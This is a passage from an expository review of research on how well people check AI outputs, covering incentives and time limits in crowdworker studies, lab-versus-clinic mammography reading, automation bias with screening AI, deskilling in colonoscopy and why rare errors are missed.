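Crowdworkers take part mainly for money, so researchers often use money to imitate the stakes of real decisions. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowdworkers making decisions with AI. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, which usually depended on accuracy. Most researchers set the amounts by rule of thumb and gave no reason for them. Twelve studies discussed how pay might have affected their results, and the few that deliberately varied pay had differing results. One found that rewards affected over-reliance, and another found that the amount at stake had no effect on people's trust in a model.

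The hotel-review experiment tested a stronger incentive. Participants normally earned $0.50 for each correct answer, but for a third of the reviews they also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer. The penalty made them spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Participants who had no explanation of the AI's advice, or one written by ChatGPT, became slightly more likely to abandon a correct first answer when the AI disagreed, while those who saw highlighted words did not.

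The most likely reason extra time didn't help is that people can barely do this task. They are right about 55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Another minute with a hotel review may reveal nothing. Higher stakes could still improve detection in tasks where careful reading exposes the error, such as finding a missing date in a legal file. Haduong and Smith note that earlier research on performance pressure suggests this.

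Mistakes at work usually risk blame or harm to someone else, and small payments in experiments may be a poor substitute for either. Evidence on responsibility is thinner than evidence on pay. Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 study in which Gazit and colleagues surveyed business managers and found that responsibility made their use of AI advice less appropriate. The study relied on what managers said they would do rather than on observed behavior. The finding is plausible because accountable people have reason to choose whatever is easiest to defend, which may be agreeing with the AI tool if their office has officially adopted it.

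Researchers can also use means other than money to make participants care. In the University of Washington thesis *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, Haduong (2025) argues that people behave more realistically when a task absorbs them and they want to do it well. In one of the thesis's methods, teams solve problems in a tower defence game that lay people can learn easily and enjoy. This may bring participants' effort closer to that of committed staff, but it does not reproduce the tedium of approving requests all day.

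### Time

Time limits have clearer effects than money. For another third of the hotel reviews, participants earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Although they normally took about that long, they finished in about 20 seconds, and their accuracy fell slightly. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

Under the time limit, participants relied on the AI less well, most clearly those who saw ChatGPT's explanations. They gave up more of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong and corrected fewer of their own mistakes when it was right. If they had simply followed the AI more often, both numbers would have risen, so the hurry seems to have made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

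*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) used logic puzzles in which participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured missed errors by counting how often people followed the wrong or second-best advice, whether or not they would have avoided the error alone.

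In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. When the AI's advice appeared with the puzzle, the timer cut the average time per puzzle from 48 to 39 seconds. Participants followed bad advice 56% of the time with the timer and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with a timer throughout or without one. Here, the timer clearly made people follow bad advice more often when the advice appeared with the puzzle. They were still about as accurate as those who had to answer before seeing the advice, probably because they also accepted more of the AI's good advice.

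The first experiment may have missed this effect because participants kept hurrying after the timer was removed. Swaroop and colleagues found that participants who had experienced the timer worked at much the same speed in later blocks without it. If habits from work last in the same way, staff used to a quota may check quickly even when they have time to spare. Studies of crowdworkers without that habit would then overestimate how carefully those staff check.

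Time pressure doesn't always increase reliance. In the pathology experiment mentioned earlier, it did not affect the rate of automation bias. Swaroop and colleagues also cite research by Cao and colleagues in which reliance rose or fell depending on the task and on when the pressure began. Time pressure's most consistent effect is on speed. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that people working without AI advice become worse at noticing that two photographs show different people when they are short of time, and also over the course of one long session.

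The size of these effects probably depends on how much spare time people had. In the first alien experiment, the timer cut the average time of people without AI help from 63 to 41 seconds with no loss of accuracy. Court attorneys who have about four minutes to check a dozen legal requirements are unlikely to have that much spare time. Participants could also keep working after the timers ran out. A real backlog could therefore reduce detection more than these experiments suggest.

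### When is following bad advice a mistake?

All these experiments treat following wrong advice as a failure. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that most researchers can't justify calling such decisions flawed. Carrying an umbrella on a day that turns out dry is not a mistake if the forecast made rain likely enough. Participants' decisions should be judged against the best response to the information they had, and researchers can do this only if they give participants enough information to work out that response.

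To work it out, a person needs to know how likely each outcome is, given what is on the screen, and how the experiment scores each choice. The rational choice is then the one with the highest expected score. Applied to verification, let p be the probability that an output is wrong, M the cost of missing an error and R the cost of rejecting a correct output. Rejecting is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)R, which is the same as

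p > R / (R + M).

A checker can miss an error or reject a correct output, and the best threshold for rejection depends on how harmful each mistake is. If they are equally harmful, the checker should reject outputs that are more likely wrong than right. If a missed error does nine times as much harm as a needless rejection, the checker should reject anything with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A participant who receives a flat fee loses nothing by either mistake, so every threshold pays the same. Participants will guess differently at what the researcher wants, and these differences will look like differences in judgement.

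Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. Thirty-nine drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of these gave participants enough information to identify the best response in at least one condition. Fourteen paid a flat rate, and only seven used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to judge them.

In their hotel-review experiment, Haduong and Smith did not tell participants how accurate the AI was. It had been right 86% of the time in testing, but the researchers selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. The only hint of this was a pair of practice reviews, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. Following an 86% accurate adviser is sensible for someone who can barely beat chance, so some of what Haduong and Smith counted as over-reliance may have been a reasonable response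 to an unusual sample.

The objection is weaker when participants can find the correct answer themselves if they make the effort. The alien puzzles came with all the rules needed to solve them, and the Greek teachers had a list showing which answers were correct. Those participants may still have been unsure how much effort a better answer was worth, but they didn't need to guess how reliable the AI or the colleague was.

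Real checkers often lack this information too. Few developers know how often their coding agent errs, and few employers say how much harm a needless rejection does. But Hullman and colleagues point out that people at work have their own goals and beliefs, which they don't automatically bring to an experiment, so leaving the information out of an experiment doesn't recreate the conditions of the job. Randomised comparisons are still valid despite this critique. Swaroop and colleagues can still conclude that a timer made people follow bad advice more often, even if some of those people were sensibly trading accuracy for speed. The criterion is least likely to carry over, because it depends on the consequences of errors, which differ between the experiment and the job.

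### Nothing at stake, or someone watching

If participants risk nothing, experiments may understate how careful people are at work. But participants also know that researchers will examine their answers, which could make them more careful than usual. Some evidence supports each view.

The longer decisions in the hotel-review experiment support the idea that low stakes reduce effort, but they don't show that low stakes reduce detection. The strongest evidence that scrutiny matters comes from a third study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which 11 people came to a lab and made the same decisions about meals while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. People who had made the decisions silently online did not share that preference. The researchers suspect that having to talk made participants analyse the explanations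 more. The group was tiny and was mostly graduate students, so the difference could also come from who took part. Talking through every decision is also a much stronger intervention than knowing that someone will look at the results.

Experiments also remove some of the people who would check badly. Swaroop and colleagues excluded 44 of 207 recruits in one experiment and 75 of 403 in another for failing the practice questions. Buçinca and colleagues dropped 17 of 200 participants from the proxy task because of their answers to questions such as what colour the sky is. These exclusions make sense when researchers want to know how people who understand a task perform it, but they also make the remaining participants look more attentive than an unscreened group would. Employers select and train staff too, but they seldom remove a reviewer's decisions from the record because the reviewer was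 distracted.

The stakes for the checker may be lower at work than they first appear, because they depend on both the size of the penalty for a careless approval and the chance that anyone traces the error back. Participants threatened with lost pay lost $0.80 for every wrong answer about a hotel review. An error in a clinical note could harm a patient, but it might also go unnoticed for years. A conscientious doctor will care about the patient regardless, but a tired or indifferent reviewer could be motivated more by a small, certain loss than by a larger penalty that may never come.

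An employer could test which view is right for its own staff by giving them known errors both in an announced test and hidden in ordinary work. Staff should catch more of the hidden errors if low stakes make people careless in experiments, and more of those in the test if scrutiny makes people careful. White and colleagues suggest hiding known matches in the candidate lists that passport staff check during ordinary work. They expect detection there to be lower than in their experiment, mainly because real matches are rare.

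## Do medical image readers perform alike in the lab and in the clinic?

In breast cancer screening, researchers have already run a version of the test that White and colleagues suggested for passport offices. A radiologist looks at mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) from a woman without symptoms and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Screening services keep the images and the decisions, and medical records later show which women had cancer. Researchers can therefore show the same radiologists the same images again in a study and compare the two sets of decisions. Few other kinds of checking allow such a direct comparison between the lab and the job.

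These comparisons test whether skilled people who look for rare faults do so equally well at work and in a study. They reveal little about automation bias or about how convincing a wrong AI output is, because they use images rather than AI outputs, and a mammogram doesn't include a recommended answer.

### How anyone knows what a radiologist missed

If a radiologist recalls a woman after screening, further imaging and sometimes a biopsy show whether she has cancer. If she is not recalled, doctors may find a missed cancer before her next screening, which they call an interval cancer. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports that radiologists in the Netherlands recalled 20,002 of 874,391 women in 2024 and found 6,303 cancers. Each year, doctors also diagnose about 2,200 cancers in women who had a negative screening result within the previous two years. If all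 of those count as misses, the programme's detection rate is about 74%.

Some interval cancers grew after the screening or didn't show up on the images, so they are not the radiologist's mistake. Experts who look back at the earlier mammograms find visible signs in 17% to 58% of interval cancers, depending on the study, and consider 14% to 35% of them missed. Screening records are far better than those of most workplaces, but they still leave some doubt about what counts as an error.

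Readers' performance at work also depends on the workplace. Gommers analysed data from three national screening programmes, in which the average reader caught 63.0% of cancers in Sweden, 70.2% in Norway and 78.2% in England. Average false alarm rates ranged from 3.5% to 5.1%. The programmes screen women of different ages at different intervals, so the gaps don't reflect skill alone. A lab study that matched the Swedish detection rate would underestimate the English rate by about 15 percentage points.

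### Better in the clinic, or better in the test?

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to judge mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with a common set that was new to all of them. Both sets contained far more abnormal cases than ordinary screening does. The researchers compared the radiologists' lab recommendations with the original clinical ones. The radiologists performed better on average in the clinic (P = 0.035) and differed less from one another there (P < 0.01). Lab studies, including the one of passport staff, may therefore exaggerate how much individual checkers vary at work.

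Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, tried to give readers the same information in the lab and in the clinic. For each of ten expert readers in New South Wales, they assembled 200 examinations from that reader's own work over the previous five years. Five readers judged their sets twice, once in their usual clinic and once in a laboratory, at least four months apart. The other five judged theirs in the laboratory without the women's earlier mammograms, which readers normally use to see what has changed.

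The researchers measured how closely the new ratings matched the original ones with Kendall's W, which has a maximum of 1. It was 0.72 for tests in the clinic, 0.73 for tests in the laboratory and 0.69 for tests without earlier images. To find out how much agreement was possible, five other readers judged one of the sets twice under identical conditions, and their W was 0.77. These numbers sound higher than they are. For two sets of ratings,

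W = (1 + ρ) / 2,

where ρ is the rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated ratings and 1 for ratings in the same order. Unrelated ratings would therefore have a W of about 0.5. The values for work against test correspond to correlations of about 0.38 to 0.46, compared with 0.54 for the identical conditions. Readers often disagreed with their own earlier judgements even when nothing about the setting had changed, and moving from work to a test added only a little more disagreement. Whether they took the test in a clinic or a laboratory hardly mattered.

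Readers performed somewhat better in the tests than at work. Soh and colleagues made 15 comparisons for individual readers. Four showed significantly higher overall accuracy in the tests, and none showed significantly lower accuracy. The researchers suspect that readers detected more cancers in the tests, although the differences in detection were not significant on their own.

Part of this improvement probably comes from how the researchers chose the cases. Each set was meant to contain ten cancers that the reader had caught at work and ten that the same reader had missed, so the selection itself set the detection rate at work to about 50%. (Five sets had fewer missed cancers because the readers hadn't missed enough.) Suppose a reader has a 70% chance of catching any of these cancers on any day. On a second reading, the reader would catch about 14 of the 20, and detection would appear to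 rise from 50% to 70% even though the reader's ability hadn't changed. A set containing only cancers that the reader had caught would create the opposite bias, because any change on a second reading would make the clinic look better than the lab.

### Known cancers in the daily workload

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided this problem by adding 100 mammograms to the routine work of 14 radiologists at a large American hospital over nine months. Fifty showed cancer and fifty were normal. The researchers gave each case a fictitious name and record, and one radiologist read it as usual. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case while reading, although anyone who tried to file an abnormal report on one then learned that it was planted. The added cases raised the share of cancers in the workload only from about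 0.3% to about 1%.

Nine months later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half the cases now showed cancer, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the group had missed 30% at work. The false alarm rate was higher in the lab (27% compared with 20%), but not significantly. Each of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six, so the images contained enough evidence for a radiologist to find these cancers.

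The formulas from signal detection theory help to separate ability from readiness to object, which here means readiness to recall a woman.

| Setting | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

At work, d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.20) ≈ 1.37. Readers went from being slightly reluctant to call a case positive at work to slightly eager in the lab. Discriminability also appears to have been higher in the lab. If only the criterion had changed, catching 88% of the cancers would have pushed the false alarm rate to about 42%, well above the 27% that the researchers observed.

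The apparent rise in discriminability is much less certain than the change in criterion. The workplace figures rest on only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, each read once. A rough calculation that treats the readings as independent gives a 95% interval for d′ at work of about 0.8 to 1.9, which includes the lab value, and an interval for c of about −0.1 to 0.4, which excludes it. Evans and colleagues also had to pool the readings of all 14 radiologists, because each saw only a handful of the planted cases. Pooling people with different criteria usually makes d′ look lower than it is for a typical member of the group. The pattern was similar for the six radiologists who took part in the lab session, but they had made only 41% of the workplace readings.

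Neither set of percentages is a good estimate of how radiologists perform on ordinary patients. Gommers reports that American radiologists recall about 10% of the women they screen, so a 20% false alarm rate suggests that the planted normal cases were unusually suspicious. Some of the planted cancers came from mammograms that another reader had judged normal.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Readers | Difference between work and study | Better performance |
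|---|---|---|---|
| Gur and colleagues | 9 | Software marked suspicious areas at work only | Work |
| Soh and colleagues | 10 | Little, except that five readers lacked earlier images in the test | Test, slightly |
| Evans and colleagues | 14 at work, 6 in the lab | Cancer in about 1% of cases at work and 50% in the lab | Lab |

Lab tests make readers look worse than they are when they leave out tools the readers normally use, and this probably explains much of the clinic's advantage in the 2008 study. Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists in that study had computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas, only at work. Rutter and Taplin also found higher detection at work, where radiologists had ultrasound and magnified images that the test left out.

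Clinical information helps in experiments too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, randomly varied whether radiologists reading chest X-rays saw the patient's history. Their assessments were on average 4% closer to an expert panel's verdict when they saw the history. The gain is small, so a missing history alone would be unlikely to produce a large gap between lab and clinic.

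All three mammography studies used enriched sets, which contain far more cancers than ordinary screening, so enrichment alone can't explain why their results conflict. But it can hide or exaggerate a difference between lab and clinic, depending on which cases the researchers choose. It also changes how often readers expect to see cancer. Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses in the clinic to the rarity of cancer, since people who seldom find a target tend to become reluctant to report one.

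Their study can't separate the effect of rarity from the effects of other differences between the lab and the clinic. They argue that lower motivation at work is an unlikely explanation, because the patients there appeared to be real. The consequences of a false alarm are harder to rule out. At work, a false alarm means an anxious woman, more tests and perhaps a recall rate above the recommended limit, while in the lab it has none of these effects. Australian standards advise recalling less than 10% of women at their first screening and less than 5% at later ones. Like rarity, such pressure would make radiologists more reluctant to recall women at work, producing more misses and fewer false alarms.

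The 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were about as accurate as the Stanford hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. This comparison is less exact than the others because it involves different radiologists and relies on software to interpret the original written reports. But the patients already had possible chest problems, so abnormal images were presumably common in the clinic as well. If the rarity of abnormal images in the clinic causes much of the gap between lab and clinic in mammography, the gap should be small for these X-rays.

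A test without readers' usual tools therefore probably underestimates their performance at work. A test with those tools but frequent errors probably overestimates detection. Which bias is larger depends on the study. Readers' decision criterion also seems to change more with the setting than their ability does.

### When the AI misses the cancer

Current screening software can score how suspicious an examination looks as well as mark the image, and a radiologist may take a low score, or no mark, as a sign that the woman is healthy. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when that sign is wrong. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas and scored each one.

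The AI was wrong about 28 of the 60 cases. On the 14 cancers that it missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They had found most of these cancers without AI, so much of the fall fits the definition of over-reliance. This 32-point fall is also larger than the 18-point gap between the lab and the clinic in the study by Evans and colleagues.

On the 14 normal cases that the AI wrongly marked, readers raised false alarms on 79% without AI but only 61% with it. Simply following the AI would have produced more false alarms. The scores may have reassured readers even when the marks were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces an example from the published study, a normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks with scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked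 something suspicious there without AI, but only two did with it. Alternatively, readers may have become less willing to recall anyone, which would reduce both detection and false alarms.

Every reader had AI on the second reading, so the apparent effect of AI could partly come from having seen the cases before. A study by Soh and colleagues makes this less likely. The five readers in that study who judged the same set twice under identical conditions had a median detection rate of 70% both times, and their false alarms didn't change either.

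Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes and found that, on cancers the AI missed, readers paused on points in the image slightly less often (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47). This decline of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half of all detections, so readers probably also interpreted what they saw differently. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists among the study's limitations its use of one vendor's software, the small number of normal cases that the AI judged correctly, and the readers' limited experience with AI.

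An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists detected breast cancer better with AI, and that they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This shift in attention could explain both benefit and harm, because looking less at unmarked tissue saves effort when the AI has marked the cancer but risks missing a cancer the AI hasn't marked.

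In the chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that showing radiologists the AI's predictions didn't improve their average performance, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists did better when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and worse when its prediction was uncertain, and these gains and losses cancelled out. They moved towards the AI's predictions, but by less than they should have.

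In the study's model, giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make people worse off, because they still move in the right direction. The harm comes from treating the AI as an independent second opinion. If a shadow on an X-ray looks suspicious to both a radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both are reacting to the same shadow. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, not both, unless people learn to correct these mistakes.

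### When AI joins a screening programme

Trials in real screening programmes give a more favourable picture. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every examination. The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10 and one read the rest, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

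| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Cancer detection was significantly higher with AI. AI did not make interval cancers much more common, which is what the trial was designed to test. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the lower rate could be due to chance, but an increase of more than 18% is unlikely. If radiologists overlooked more of the cancers that the AI missed, other gains largely made up for it.

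Trials and reader studies measure detection rates slightly differently. A reader study has a fixed list of cancers, whereas the trial's list consists of those found at screening plus those that surfaced afterwards, so it grows when screening finds more. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, the fall is only about 0.6. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably wouldn't have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

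*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The radiologists could choose whether to use AI. After statistical adjustment, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they recalled slightly fewer women with AI. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment matters because some radiologists read examinations in the AI viewer when the AI had tagged them as normal, then switched to their usual software for the others, which left more of the easy cases in the AI group.

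The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal before the radiologist opened them. It also had a "safety net" that warned radiologists only if they had found nothing suspicious in an examination that the AI rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. When the study appeared, nobody knew how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings had been correct, because finding out would take two to three years of follow-up.

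### Why both results can be true

A reader study can include as many AI errors as the researchers want, while a trial includes only those that occur. This matters because, as with Shi and colleagues' online raters, the overall effect depends on how often the AI errs. Let m be the share of cancers that the AI misses, L the number of points by which it lowers readers' detection of those cancers and G the number of points by which it raises their detection of the others. Then

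overall change in detection = (1 − m)G − mL.

In Taib and colleagues' study, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, so m was 35%, and L was 32 points. AI would have to raise detection of the other cancers by more than 17 points to break even. The AI version used in the Swedish trial did much better on real screening data. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, it gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If m is 13% and L is still 32 points, a gain of about 5 points on the other cancers is enough to break even.

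The 13% makes the AI look better than it is, because it comes from cancers that radiologists had found. Only 45% of interval cancers received the highest score. But radiologists had already missed those cancers without this AI, so the AI could reduce detection less there. A score below 10 also isn't necessarily a complete miss, and L could differ in routine work. The calculation shows only that a large loss on the AI's errors is compatible with an overall gain.

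In the German study, the software computed its tags for every examination but showed them only to radiologists who used the AI viewer. Radiologists in the control group, who did not see the tags, found 25 cancers in the 107,164 examinations tagged "normal", or 23 per 100,000. Those in the AI group found 20 in 154,891, or 13 per 100,000. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36, so the tag may have caused radiologists to overlook about 16 cancers. The safety net led them to 204, although a second reader might have caught some of those anyway.

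This estimate is fragile because the numbers are small enough that chance could almost explain the difference, and radiologists' choices about which examinations to open with AI could have contributed to it. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the reader study, and the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with a normal tag, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a warning. Easy examinations take less time anyway, so the times don't prove that the tag made anyone careless. Eisemann and colleagues themselves suggest that such labels may reduce unnecessary recalls through automation bias.

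The trials evaluate a whole screening procedure, including which examinations get two readers and when a radiologist sees the AI's opinion. Their results may not hold for a hospital that uses the same software differently. A reader study is more useful for deciding how to display the AI's opinion, since it shows which errors people fail to correct. But a hospital can learn little from the study's average about how many cancers it will miss unless it also knows how often the AI errs on its own patients.

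### Months of using AI

Most reader studies have people use AI for only a few hours, which is too short to show whether relying on it changes their skills. Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors with visual tasks.

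*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier patients and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

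The comparison is observational, and other things may have changed between the two periods. The patients were different people, and nobody knows how many had adenomas. If a fifth fewer patients had them in the second period, the rate would have fallen by about as much even if the doctors' ability hadn't changed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could remain. The centres were also busier, with colonoscopies rising from 795 to 1,382 (including those done with AI), and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas.

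Even if AI caused the fall, it might not have made the doctors less skilled. People who get used to having help may search less carefully when they don't have it, a change in effort that they could reverse. Stronger evidence would come from randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing both groups without AI on similar patients.

The readers in the mammography experiment, who found 71% of the AI's missed cancers when working without help, had little experience with such software, so their habits had formed without it. If regular use weakens unaided searching, radiologists who have worked with AI for years would find fewer of those cancers alone, and might miss more than 61% of them when the AI's output is falsely reassuring.

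## What changes when AI errors are rare?

In many of the experiments described so far, at least a third of the AI's answers were wrong. Few organisations would keep a system that was wrong so often, so people who check AI at work are usually looking for much rarer errors. Most research on finding rare things uses images. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, participants searched for targets in cluttered pictures loosely resembling luggage X-rays. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, according to Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Psychologists call this pattern the prevalence effect,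 where prevalence is the share of pictures that contain a target. When people check AI outputs, the targets are errors and the prevalence is the base rate of errors.

### Why people miss rare targets

Suppose a searcher notices an ambiguous shape in a picture. It may well be a target if half the pictures contain one, but it probably isn't if only one in a hundred does. So when targets are rare, the searcher adopts a stricter criterion, which means wanting more evidence before reporting a target.

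After dozens of fruitless searches, people also tend to give up sooner on a picture in which they have found nothing, sometimes before they have looked at the target. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that people's criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, while their discriminability (d′) and the time they took to answer "present" did not. Kunar also cites eye-tracking research by Rich and colleagues, in which people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare and more often failed to look directly at the target. Psychologists still disagree about how much early stopping matters. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that early stopping does not explain the effect in dynamic search, where the display keeps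 changing.

The signal detection formulas don't fully separate a stricter standard of evidence from incomplete checking. A checker who skips half the material will report fewer real faults and fewer false ones, so the calculated criterion looks stricter even if the checker's standard of evidence hasn't changed. The difference matters to an employer because telling this checker to be more suspicious would not make them read the other half.

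Some misses happen because people press the wrong key by mistake. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 young adults look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and let half of them press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Pictures with a target | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
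| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People who could correct their answers missed few rare targets, so many of those who couldn't had probably pressed "absent" out of habit and noticed the target just afterwards. But Kunar lists several later experiments in which people still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones after the researchers had removed these motor errors. Motor errors therefore explain only part of the effect, and probably matter most in fast, repetitive tasks.

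The most comprehensive analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while d′ showed no reliable change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because some studies with weaker results were never published, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data. The average may therefore be too high, but bias is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

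### Knowing that errors are rare

People can adjust to a low base rate only if they have some idea it is low. In experiments they often learn this from feedback after each answer. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger with this feedback than without it, and they conclude that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces that give little. They also cite a face-matching experiment by Papesh and colleagues in which the effect appeared only with feedback. So White and colleagues' prediction that passport officers detect fewer matches at work than in a test may depend on whether the officers realise how rare matches are.

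Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe research by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories, such as threatening and harmless faces. As threatening faces became rarer, people counted more of the ambiguous ones as threatening. A checker who seldom sees a serious error might likewise start objecting to trivial ones.

People can also learn that targets are rare by being told. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, but a screen before each set said how common targets would be, and people without the correction key still missed 31% of the rarest targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students knew that 10% of the blood cells they were about to see were cancerous. They missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, without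 any feedback during the main task. Someone checking an AI system with a good reputation may behave like these students, even if they get no feedback on individual decisions.

Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment with 290 people on a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Cancerous cells always appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. Participants also saw practice images with known answers, mixed in with the rest. Cancerous cells appeared in half of the practice images for some groups and in 20% for others. The groups that saw more cancerous cells in practice missed fewer of them in the images that needed labels, but raised more false alarms. This suggests that people carry expectations from one stream of cases to another, so an employee who has just used a very accurate AI tool might be slower to object to a worse one.

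Since everyone who checks the same system faces the same low base rate, adding reviewers can help less than expected. If each person independently has a probability p of being right, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. The students were right about slightly fewer than half of the rare cancerous cells, and when Epping and colleagues took the majority answer of seven students, it missed even more of them. Under the less extreme conditions, majorities did better than individuals.

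Some kinds of error can also be much rarer than the overall error rate suggests. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see. Still, a reviewer who often corrects an AI's clumsy wording could be badly prepared for the one output in a thousand that contains an invented fact.

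### Vigilance and complacency

The prevalence effect differs from the decline in vigilance, in which people get worse at detecting infrequent signals the longer they watch for them. A break might restore someone who has been checking for two hours, but it would not make errors more common. Wolfe points out that classic vigilance experiments also use brief signals, which an inattentive observer can miss. A medical image, by contrast, stays on the screen until the reader moves on, as do most AI outputs.

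*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people looking for a common and a rare target in the same session missed the rare one more often. Fatigue or a wandering mind should affect both targets, so these probably don't explain the difference.

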